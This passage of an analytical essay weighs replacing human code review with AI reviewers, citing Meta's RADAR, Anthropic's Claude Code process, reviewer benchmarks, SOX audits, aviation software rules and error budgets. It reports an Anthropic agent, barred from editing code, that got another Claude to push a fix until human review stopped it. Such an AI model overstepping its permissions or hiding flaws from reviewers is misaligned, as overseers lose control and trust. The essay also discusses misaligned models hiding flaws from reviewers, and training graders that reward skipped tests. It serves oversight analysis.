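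The most serious problem is that investigators study failures and rarely count the times when someone skipped the same check and nothing happened. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 releases and 10 of them fail badly. Investigators find that 8 of the 10 had skipped a second review. This sounds damning, but it is consistent with two very different situations:

| | Failures among releases that skipped the review | Failures among releases that had it |
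|---|---|---|
| Most releases skip it | 8 of 8,000 (0.1%) | 2 of 2,000 (0.1%) |
| Few releases skip it | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2 of 9,200 (0.02%) |

The investigators would write the same ten postmortems for both rows, even though the review makes no difference in the first and releases that skip it in the second fail 46 times as often as those that get it.

Studying smaller incidents helps a little, because it should reveal some faults before they do serious harm. Amazon says its internal reviews cover incidents whether or not they affected customers, but these reviews still begin only after something has gone wrong. To measure how much a second review helps, a firm has to record every release that went without one, including those that nobody had reason to investigate. Amazon could have started with its 335 systems by comparing the changes that got two reviews with changes made to the same systems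 in the previous 90 days.

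## When automated review can replace human review

Amazon responded to its outages by requiring two reviews for changes to its critical systems. Meta has reduced review for changes it considers safe, and now merges many of them without anyone reading them. Both policies could be right, because a second reader may be well worth the time for payment code but not for a change that deletes unused code.

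### The case for less human review

Human review missed many faults even before AI. Clinton notes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that security bugs regularly ship worldwide despite human review.

Many reviewers also approve code they only partly understand. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. While 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, 58% said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and would benefit if human review looked inadequate. Still, the answers are consistent with what Newman and colleagues heard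 from developers elsewhere.

If people cannot read every change closely, they should concentrate on the riskiest ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). In one of the paper's examples, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as a change outside it (60 ÷ 10, divided by 40 ÷ 90).

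The ten reviewers who have 3,000 minutes a week to review 200 changes could use such a score to divide their time. They could leave the 100 safest changes to a machine, spend an hour on each of the 20 riskiest, and still have 22.5 minutes for each of the other 80, compared with 15 minutes per change if they split their time evenly.

### How Meta's system approves a change

Over a year at Meta, the amount of code in each change that people merged grew by 106%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which checks a change in several stages and sends it to a person if it fails any of them.

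At Meta, a change must first be eligible for automated review. Many of the company's AI-generated changes come from runbooks, which are saved instructions for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, people have rarely rejected or reverted its changes, and enough of its changes have been merged to judge its record. Each runbook also has a daily limit, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes. For human-written changes, eligibility depends partly on the author's role and experience.

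Static checks then apply fixed rules. They exclude open-source code, financially regulated code, and anything that requires an additional review.

The next check is the risk score. Most AI sources can merge only changes that fall in the safest 20%, though trusted runbooks can merge those in the safest 50%. The default limit for code that people write is 5%. Each part of Meta can set its own limits, and one has in effect switched the score off for AI-generated changes and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

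The automated reviewer is a language model that reads the code and classifies each edit as safe or risky. Safe edits include deleting unused code and adding tests. Risky edits include logic errors, security weaknesses and major restructuring. The reviewer approves a change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

The automated tests must also be in an acceptable state. An approved AI-generated change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. The author of a human-written change can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it afterward, or skip this step if the change meets stricter criteria.

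The changes that skip the AI reviewer come from programs that make the same mechanical edit throughout the codebase without using AI. People approve each program once instead of approving every edit, which seems a sensible use of their time.

### What Meta's safety figures leave open

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted its changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and its changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

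These ratios don't show that AI reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. In the following invented example, the AI reviewer is worse than the people it replaces:

| Who reviews the low-risk changes | Incidents per 100,000 low-risk changes | Incidents per 100,000 other changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 500 | 1/100 |
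| AI | 10 | 500 | 1/50 |

Switching to AI doubles the incidents among low-risk changes, yet the firm can still report a rate one-fiftieth of that for other changes.

The firm might still be right to switch. If a human review takes 30 minutes, the firm saves 50,000 hours and has five extra incidents, which is 10,000 hours saved per extra incident. Reviewers could probably prevent more than one incident with 10,000 hours if they spent them on riskier changes. An automated reviewer can therefore be worth using even if it is worse than a person, provided the firm spends the saved time reviewing riskier code instead of just cutting review hours.

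Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They add that experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their conclusion supports RADAR more directly than the ratios do, but it depends on judging after the fact what a reviewer would have noticed.

Meta also raised one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say safety did not get worse, but they give one overall set of ratios instead of separate figures for before and after the increase. A firm could learn more by comparing changes just inside the limit with those just outside it, because the two groups would be about equally risky but only those inside would have gone without human review.

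The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". This cannot be true, because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. The real reduction is about 70% if human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, or about 77% if they took 330% longer. The paper separately reports a 35% cut in the time changes spend in review, which is arithmetically possible.

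### How AI developers review their own code

Within months, Anthropic went from having AI comment on pull requests to having AI approve them. In March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a tool that commented on pull requests but left approval to people. With the tool, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

Anthropic's June report on AI-built AI describes a test of an automated reviewer on past code. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Because those bugs had got past every check in use at the time, the result is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but a weaker reason to remove a human one. It doesn't show how many bugs people caught that the AI would have missed.

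By October, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was merging some changes without human approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the author's session. Several agents then look for bugs, others vote on the findings, and a separate review covers security. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Anthropic employees try the new version before other users get it, and the team can quickly undo a bad change.

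According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's critique of the process, a person must always review some parts of the code, including billing and the automatic updater. The team also stops an AI review after three rounds, having once found that a pull request had gone through more than 50 overnight.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, in which case the change gets no independent human review. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that developers reverted fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but if the number merged had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

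InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That may be normal for a large program, but Storey would also call it a risk of cognitive debt. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* described a similar arrangement for customers, who can specify how many people must approve changes to each part of their code and where Claude may approve them.

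StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further by forbidding human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a process in which people supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test the code until it satisfies them. McCarthy also suggests that a firm spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room to improve. That is $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days, so StrongDM is not simply trying to save money on checking.

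The evidence from OpenAI consists of individual researchers' remarks, which do not describe company policy. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Other teams at OpenAI may review code more closely.

### When unread code trains the next model

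If an unread change breaks the online shop's checkout, a developer can revert it. A mistake in the code that trains an AI model can be much harder to undo, because the model may already have learned from it. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such a flaw may be impossible to detect, and that repairing it requires retraining the model.

Suppose an agent writes the program that scores a new model's work during training, and the program mistakenly gives full marks to code that skips a failing test. The model learns to skip tests. When it later writes and reviews the code for its successor, it may approve code that skips tests. Correcting the scoring program does not change the model already trained with it.

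Anthropic's June report raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. This is a prediction, and AI developers' tests might reveal the problem. But developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so tests run just before release may come too late. Agents may also have written some of the tests.

A misaligned author would also be harder for reviewers to catch than a careless one. Ordinary mistakes can occur anywhere, but a model trying to get a flaw past its reviewers would put it where they were least likely to look. A low rate of missed bugs in ordinary code would not show that a reviewer could catch flaws hidden this way.

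### How accurate AI reviewers are

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 review tasks involving human-confirmed bugs from 98 open-source and two industrial codebases. In its first five comments, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found afterward.

These figures suggest that people and AI catch different bugs. If *h* is the share of bugs that people find before merging, then the AI reviewer catches:

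0.796 × *h* + 0.642 × (1 − *h*)

| People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 75% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
| 80% | 77% | 93% |

On these figures, the AI reviewer catches more bugs than human reviewers do, unless the humans find at least 76% of the bugs before merging. Using both is best in every row. But the figures cover only bugs that someone eventually found, and the models may have been trained on some of this open-source code.

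Results were much less favorable in another test, *CR-Bench-v2*, for which Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 584 pull requests that had introduced a known defect. The best reviewers detected about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two tests used different bugs and scoring methods, so the gap doesn't show which is more realistic. Because the results differ so much, a firm cannot assume that a published error rate holds for its own code.

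AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study that gave twelve current models matched pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

That range matters a lot when most changes are sound. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the reviewer catches 39 of them:

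| Correct changes rejected | False alarms | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 67% |
| 59% | 566 | 6% |

Developers who get 15 false alarms for each real one will probably start ignoring them, as Knight's staff ignored their automated emails.

An agent that acts on a false alarm can also break working code. Imbue (2026), an AI company, had one agent write code, another review it, and a third correct it. In over 70% of trials the test score did not change, although some corrections fixed real flaws that the tests did not cover. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) makes a good case for judging a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct, and for counting the faults the reviewer introduces as well as those it removes.

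### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. An agent reviewing its own code may miss the same problems it missed when writing it, and adding more copies of the agent as reviewers may not help much.

Suppose one AI reviewer misses 30% of faults. If three reviewers made independent mistakes, all three would miss only 2.7% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But suppose all three use the same model, and it never detects 20% of faults and misses one in eight of the rest. A single reviewer still misses 30%, and the three together miss 20.2%.

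Having a model review code in a fresh session can remove part of the problem. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it appeared to be someone else's. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-source models. None of them were reasoning models, so newer ones may do better. The Claude Code team's second agent works in a fresh session, which should help.

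Clinton says Anthropic's separate, narrowly focused review agents do not share blind spots. But paddo disagrees, because every reviewer in the Claude Code process is Claude. In paddo's trials on one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time.

paddo also had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 reviews they found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice. The sample is small, though, because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews. Another Claude review might also have found some of them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured an overlap of 52.2% between the findings of reviews by the same model, so a repeat review often turns up something new.

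Using a different company's model makes errors less alike but probably not independent. The same paper cites research showing that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Agents may also cooperate when they are supposed to check each other. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that was allowed to investigate failures but not to change the code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude that could write code to push a fix. A human review stopped the change.

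Running the code is a useful check because it does not depend on another model's opinion. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests, among other checks. The developer states a property of the code that should always hold, such as that a sale followed by a full refund leaves the customer's balance unchanged, and a program tries thousands of cases to find an exception. But an agent that has misunderstood how gift cards are taxed may write a property that enforces the mistake.

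Automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a program can do, can find bugs that AI models and ordinary tests are unlikely to catch. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, reports that Amazon's cloud business found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects by combining automated reasoning with AI. Some appear only when events happen in an unusual order. Three machines can complete one round of a common agreement procedure in over 90,000 orders, far too many for a reviewer to consider one by one. Amazon is offering the method to customers, so it has a reason to stress what other tools miss.

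### Trusting a machine's approval too much

Keeping a human reviewer does not help much if that person trusts the AI reviewer. Suppose the AI catches 70% of faults and a person working independently catches half of the rest, for a total of 85%. If the person sees the AI's approval, reads less carefully and catches only a quarter of the rest, the total falls to 77.5%.

In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms but not faults the AI reviewer didn't flag.

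Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that people stop reading carefully after enough requests to approve an agent's actions. A firm that requires human approval for every change may therefore get less scrutiny than one that requires it for a tenth of them, and may overestimate how well it is protected.

AI reviewers can also accept misleading descriptions of a change, as they did in some of the tests in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. When an agent writes both the code and a confident description of it, the description could mislead both the human and the AI reviewer.

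### Risk scores that learned from older code

A risk score has to be trained on past changes, and until recently people wrote most of them. The score may reflect, for example, that large changes by newcomers often cause trouble, but that pattern is little help in judging a large, tidy change from an agent with no employment history. Adams and colleagues do not report how accurate Meta's score is for AI-generated code alone.

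A limit such as "the safest 50%" can also hide a general rise in risk. If every change became twice as risky, the same half would still qualify. A firm can avoid this by capping the predicted number of incidents instead, though the prediction might be wrong for new kinds of code.

Meta's 60-day record for each runbook provides some protection because it is based on the outcomes of that runbook's own changes. The protection is much stronger for runbooks that make more changes. By the formula used earlier for CrowdStrike's successful updates, after 600 changes without an incident (10 a day), the incident rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%. After 120,000 changes (2,000 a day), the limit is 0.0025%. But 60 days would have been too short to catch a defect that took more than 100 days to cause a failure, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage.

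### Conditions for replacing a human reviewer

Before a firm lets an AI reviewer approve changes, it should know how often the reviewer is wrong about the firm's own code. DoorDash tests AI reviewers on past pull requests that had real problems, ones that had almost none, which expose false alarms, and ones that developers later reverted or urgently repaired.

Anthropic first runs new AI reviewers in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where people must approve the reviewers' comments. Staff also try to get malicious changes past them. This is better than relying only on past incidents, which cannot include kinds of fault nobody has noticed. A firm could also run the randomized trial described earlier on its eligible changes to get the comparison missing from Meta's ratios.

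Random human audits should continue after the switch, because models, code and developers' habits change. If people read 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no serious fault, the highest plausible share of faulty approvals is about 1%. If the auditors notice only half of all serious faults, that limit rises to about 2%. At 30 minutes each, the audits would take 150 hours, which is modest for a firm that merges thousands of changes a month. Anthropic examines a sample weighted toward riskier approvals. That should find more faults, but a firm also needs some random checks to test whether the approvals it labels low-risk really are.

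The firm should also decide in advance which results would lead it to restore human review. Meta can pause automation for any use that causes a safety incident, and the Claude Code team treats a rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has only moved the human work to a later stage. Such a rule works best with a numerical threshold, such as three serious faults in 300 audits. Otherwise, managers who have already promised the savings can explain away each new result.

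Fault counts do not show whether people still understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The audits are still only a proposal and would take skilled people's time, but they seem well suited to code that trains the next model.

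Someone also has to be responsible for the result. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it, and a system merges it automatically. Respondents were divided, with 48% naming the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does.

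Accountability can also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. CodeRabbit applies a version of this to its own engineers. Most of their low-risk changes ship without human review, but engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose that freedom until their record improves.

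The decision to let a machine approve a whole class of changes needs its own named owner. Naming the person who requested each change is not enough, because that person usually wants it to merge. The owner should have the authority to switch automatic approval off without missing an output target as a result.

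## Internal controls that have kept checks in place

The person who owns an automatic approval rule may want to suspend it just when a manager needs a release to go out. Whether the owner can do so depends partly on how the firm designed its internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or detect errors and that an auditor can test. A control is more likely to stay in place under pressure if it blocks releases by default, leaves a record, and lets someone outside the delivery team test it.

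If a control blocks by default, people have to act to bypass it, so they cannot skip it by forgetting. Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not stop trading when the firm reached it. The online shop could set its merge tool to block any change to the checkout code until someone other than the author approves it.

Recording a decision allows other people to question it. At TSB, nobody recorded the decision to drop the joint data-center test, so senior managers never had a chance to object. Outside testing helps because people tend to conclude that their own controls work, as Knight did in its 2011 assessment.

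Emergencies sometimes justify skipping a check, so a company would probably allow overrides. If the tool logs every override and someone outside the team counts them, that person can tell an occasional exception, such as one on the Friday before Christmas, from a growing habit. A rise from 5 overrides in January to 20 in March would reveal a drift toward unreviewed changes well before a serious fault did.

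### How an accounting law reaches software

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, or SOX. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its controls over financial reporting each year. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must also examine and report on those controls, though smaller companies are exempt.

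The Act affects code because software produces the numbers in the accounts. Suppose the online shop is a public company. A program calculates its sales, the tax it owes, and its customers' unspent gift-card balances. Anyone who can change that program without another person's approval can change the accounts, by mistake or on purpose. Companies therefore apply separation of duties to such programs, meaning no one person can both make and approve a change.

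The auditing standard for section 404 gives companies a further reason to control changes. The standard, *AS 2201*, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the Act created to oversee auditors. It allows an auditor who has tested an automatic calculation to rely on that test the following year if the calculation has not changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. A company with poor change controls may have to pay for the same tests every year.

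An auditor could test the shop's approvals by taking a list of every change that reached the live system, choosing some at random, and asking for proof that a second person approved each one before its release. The list should come from the live system, because the approval tool may have no record of changes that bypassed it. If a share *f* of all changes lacked approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes includes at least one of them is:

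chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

An audit that samples 25 changes has a 93% chance of including at least one unapproved change if 10% of all changes lacked approval, but only a 22% chance if 1% did. Such an audit is therefore likely to detect frequent lapses in approval but will usually miss rare ones.

Several of the PCAOB's rules would be useful for code review. An auditor must test a control directly and cannot infer from a lack of errors in the accounts that the control works. By that standard, the company with the doubling target could not have used its steady share of reverts as proof that its reviews were working. Auditors also may not rely on tests by people with little objectivity, however competent.

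A control can also be deficient because the person performing it lacks the necessary competence. This could apply to a reviewer who approves AI-generated code without understanding it, though an auditor would struggle to detect that from a log of approvals.

The audits also leave out most software. Auditors can ignore controls whose failure could not plausibly cause a material error in the accounts, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. The audit would probably not cover a security hole in the shop's customer chat or confusing code that will slow developers down for years.

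### The code that Meta still sends to people

Meta's RADAR system merges many low-risk changes without human review, but it excludes code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley, whether a person or an AI model wrote the change. Adams and colleagues list the exclusion for human-written changes among those that protect areas where "constraints require human judgment".

Meta had strong reasons to automate as much as it could, because some of its large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Each part of the company can adjust some of RADAR's settings, but Adams and colleagues do not list the SOX exclusion among the adjustable ones.

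This is one company's policy, and it does not show that people read the excluded code carefully. Some excluded changes may be so simple that a human reader adds nothing, and Meta may have kept the rule mainly to avoid trouble with its auditors. Even so, Meta kept human review in an area where an outsider can test the controls, while removing it from many other low-risk changes.

### Evidence on the benefits and costs of section 404

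Some evidence links weak controls over information technology to poorer information inside the company. In *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems*, Li, Peters and colleagues (2010) used data from 2004 to 2006 to compare managers' earnings forecasts with the results their companies later reported. They measured each forecast error as a percentage of the share price.

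| State of the company's controls | Annual observations | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,708 | 0.9% |
| Material weakness unrelated to IT | 277 | 1.6% |
| Material weakness in IT | 40 | 4.1% |

For a $50 share, the average error was about 45 cents at companies with effective controls and $2.05 at those with IT weaknesses.

The group published a larger version in *MIS Quarterly* in 2012, with data up to 2008. Shortly before it appeared, *CFO*, a magazine for finance executives, reported average errors of 3.6% at companies with IT weaknesses and 1.2% at companies with no material weaknesses. More than half of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as size, profitability and growth. Weaknesses in data processing had three times the effect of weaknesses in access and security. Data-processing weaknesses include poor management of program changes,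 so they are the closest to code review.

These results do not show that better change controls would have improved the forecasts. In the earlier sample, 38% of the companies with IT weaknesses lost money that year, compared with 8% of those with effective controls. Bad management could easily cause both poor controls and poor forecasts, and statistical adjustments may not remove that influence. The research measured forecasts, not software faults.

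After the audits began, the share of larger public companies reporting an IT weakness fell from 3.6% in 2004 to less than 1% in 2009, according to CFO magazine. Companies may have repaired their controls because an auditor was going to test them, though auditors may also have become more lenient. TSB's experience supports an IT auditor's comment to the magazine that change controls do not always protect against a manager who sets an unrealistic deadline and leaves too little time for testing.

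*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) comes closer to measuring what outside testing adds. It estimates the effects of letting small companies report on their controls without an auditor's opinion.

| Effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Savings on audit fees | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance at companies that left undisclosed weaknesses unrepaired | $719 million |
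| Delayed fall in the market value of companies that did not disclose weaknesses | $935 million |

The loss in operating performance alone is nearly twice the savings. Adding the $935 million to that loss would be wrong, because much of that sum probably moved between shareholders. Those who sold before the bad news gained at the expense of those who bought.

The savings also exclude the time that a company's own staff would have spent on the audit. Every exempt company benefited a little from the exemption, while the harm occurred at the fraction that misreported their controls. A careful small company could therefore object, with some justification, that it would be paying for an audit requirement that mainly exposes careless companies.

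The audit is expensive but not ruinous for an individual company. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined a sample of companies as they lost their exemption. Its report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 (13%), about the annual cost of one developer in the earlier example, and then generally leveled off.

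GAO also looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Among those exempt from the auditor's test, 73% reported ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. The samples were small and GAO warns against generalizing from them, so the difference adds only weak support for outside testing.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed changing which companies need the auditor's report. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the agency's estimate that 80.8% of domestic public companies would not need one under the proposal. These companies account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, so most of the largest software companies would still need the report.

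According to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), the requirement would apply only to companies that have reported publicly for at least 60 months and have at least $2 billion in publicly held shares. A newly listed AI developer would therefore be exempt for five years, however large it was. Under the current rules, a new company can get a five-year exemption only if its annual revenue is below $1.235 billion. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress intended the exemption as a temporary transition for young companies, while the proposal would make exemption the permanent default for most companies.

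Managers would still have to assess their own controls, but the findings of Ge and colleagues suggest that some would miss weaknesses or fail to report them.

### Independent checking in aircraft software

Aviation engineers decide how much independent checking a program needs based on how much harm it could do. Their main software standard, DO-178C, came out in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts compliance with it as a way to show that aircraft software is ready for approval.

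Engineers first assess the worst effect a failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developers must meet. One objective is to show that the code carries out its requirements, and others concern how thoroughly the tests cover it. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
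|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | E | 0 | 0 |

The developers must keep evidence for each objective to get the aircraft's software approved. The independent person can work for the same company. A tool can replace that person, but if nobody will check its output, the company must first show that the tool is reliable enough. An AI reviewer would probably have difficulty meeting this requirement because it can give different answers about the same code.

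Commercial flying is very safe, but so many things contribute to this that nobody can say how much is due to the independence rules. The Boeing 737 MAX gives clearer evidence of how such a system can weaken. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings.

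The MCAS software appears to have done what its specification called for, so checking the code against the specification would not have exposed the danger. The more serious mistakes came earlier. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would react quickly and correctly. A more severe rating would have called for a more rigorous analysis of what could go wrong. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know about the change.

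The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Delegation has practical advantages, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to check everything. But Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a House committee that investigated the crashes.

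When a software company lets AI approve low-risk changes, a risky change can skip human review if Claude Code's classifier or Meta's risk score wrongly rates it as safe. Someone outside the delivery team should therefore test how the company classifies changes, as well as how it reviews the ones it considers risky.

### Google's error budgets

Sarbanes-Oxley audits and aircraft approvals depend on people checking evidence, while an error budget stops releases when a service's measured failures exceed a set limit. Google's reliability engineers developed error budgets to settle arguments between those who want to release new features and those who have to keep the service running.

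The company first sets a reliability target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly. The budget is the number of failures that the target allows:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of requests

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets an error budget for a fictional game service that receives a million requests in four weeks. With a target of 99.9% success, 1,000 requests can fail. If more fail in any four-week period, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target.

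Suppose the online shop has the same traffic and adopts the same target. It normally has 500 failed requests in four weeks, which is half its budget, the same share assumed in a set of Google Cloud scenarios. A faulty change then makes 40% of requests fail for an hour, adding about 600 failures. The total of about 1,100 is over budget, so releases stop.

If the shop does nothing else, it has to wait four weeks for the bad hour to drop out of the count. But if its developers halve the ordinary failures, the total falls below 1,000 after about 11 days. The developers can therefore release new features sooner by making the service more reliable.

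Unlike the share of changes that developers revert, the number of failures rises when a team merges more code of the same quality. Suppose each change causes an average of 5 failed requests, on top of the usual 500:

| Changes in four weeks | Failures per change | Total failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 900 | Releases continue |
| 160 | 5 | 1,300 | Releases stop |
| 160 | 2.5 | 900 | Releases continue |

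A team that doubles its output has to halve its failures per change or lose the ability to release. This gives developers with an output target a reason to care about review, since a fault they miss can keep them from releasing next month.

Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing code during a release freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. AI makes the pile larger. The ten reviewers' team, with 200 changes a week, would have 800 waiting after a four-week freeze. Thurgood's policy reduces this risk by requiring the team to work on reliability if its own bug or mistake used up the error budget. In the Google Cloud scenarios, the reliability engineers block releases only if the budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

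The rule also needs support from senior managers. Google's *Implementing SLOs* advises adopting error budgets only once everyone with a stake in the service has approved the reliability target, called a service level objective (SLO), and the organization has committed in writing to act on it. In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes about the count. That could be awkward at a company like the one with the doubling target, where the chief technology officer set that target. Someone with no output target of their own would be a safer choice.

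An error budget covers only the failures that the company counts. If an online shop wrongly charged tax on gift cards, the server would still answer the request successfully, and the budget would not change. Security holes and confusing code don't use up the budget either, and a defect that causes trouble months later counts against whichever team is releasing then. The reasoning behind the policy is good, but the evidence is mostly Google's own experience. Google's documents explain how the policy works but do not measure whether services that use it fail less often.

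### Why an approval board is a poor substitute

Many developers would object that controls like these slow a company down without making its software safer. The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report from DORA, a Google research group that surveys people who build and run software, gives them some support. Respondents whose changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

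The survey cannot prove that boards cause slow delivery. A company with fragile software may set up a board because its releases keep failing, and people who dislike their board may describe their work more negatively. But a simple example shows why a board would add little. If the ten reviewers' team sends its 200 changes a week to a board that meets for two hours every two weeks, the board has 18 seconds for each change, and its members did not write the code and may never have read it. The 400 changes also wait to be released together, so if the release fails, any of them could be the cause.

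The finding counts only against having outsiders approve every change. They can still test whether a control works without delaying any changes, as a Sarbanes-Oxley auditor does by sampling 25 changes months later. DORA itself advised having colleagues review changes during development and using automation to enforce the rules, including separation of duties.

Peer review and automatic gates do different jobs:

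| | Peer review | Automatic gate |
|---|---|---|
| Question it can answer | Does this change make sense? | Does this change meet a fixed condition? |
| Typical condition or concern | The tax exemption covers too many products | Someone other than the author has approved, and the tests pass |
| Effect of a tight deadline | The reader may skim | None, unless someone overrides or rewrites the rule |
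| What an outsider can test | That an approval exists, and sometimes whether the reviewer understood the change | The rule itself and every override |

An approval gate and enough time for reviewers work best together. A gate can guarantee that a second person approved the change to the gift-card code, but only that person can notice that the exemption is wrong. A busy team without a gate can stop asking for reviews, as the online shop did in the earlier example. If a team has a gate but its reviewers are short of time, they just approve changes without comment. Amazon's temporary two-review rule for critical systems also depended on reviewers having enough time.

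In 2019, DORA recommended review by a colleague as a lighter alternative to an approval board. At companies where AI has multiplied the number of changes, that review has become the bottleneck. A company can still apply the same principle by letting automation handle changes that meet strict conditions, having colleagues review the rest, and having outsiders sample both.

### Testing whether anyone understands the code

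Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies developing the most advanced AI models. Logs cannot show whether a reviewer understood a change, so an auditor would ask the reviewer. Each audit would cover one piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model learns. That work might include hundreds of commits and many pull requests.

The process resembles an oral examination:

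1. The auditors study the code, the results and the record of decisions without telling the team that they have chosen its work.
2. They give the team short notice of a meeting, so that nobody has time to learn what they should have known already.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains how the work functions, why they built it that way, and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to analyze it or produce answers.
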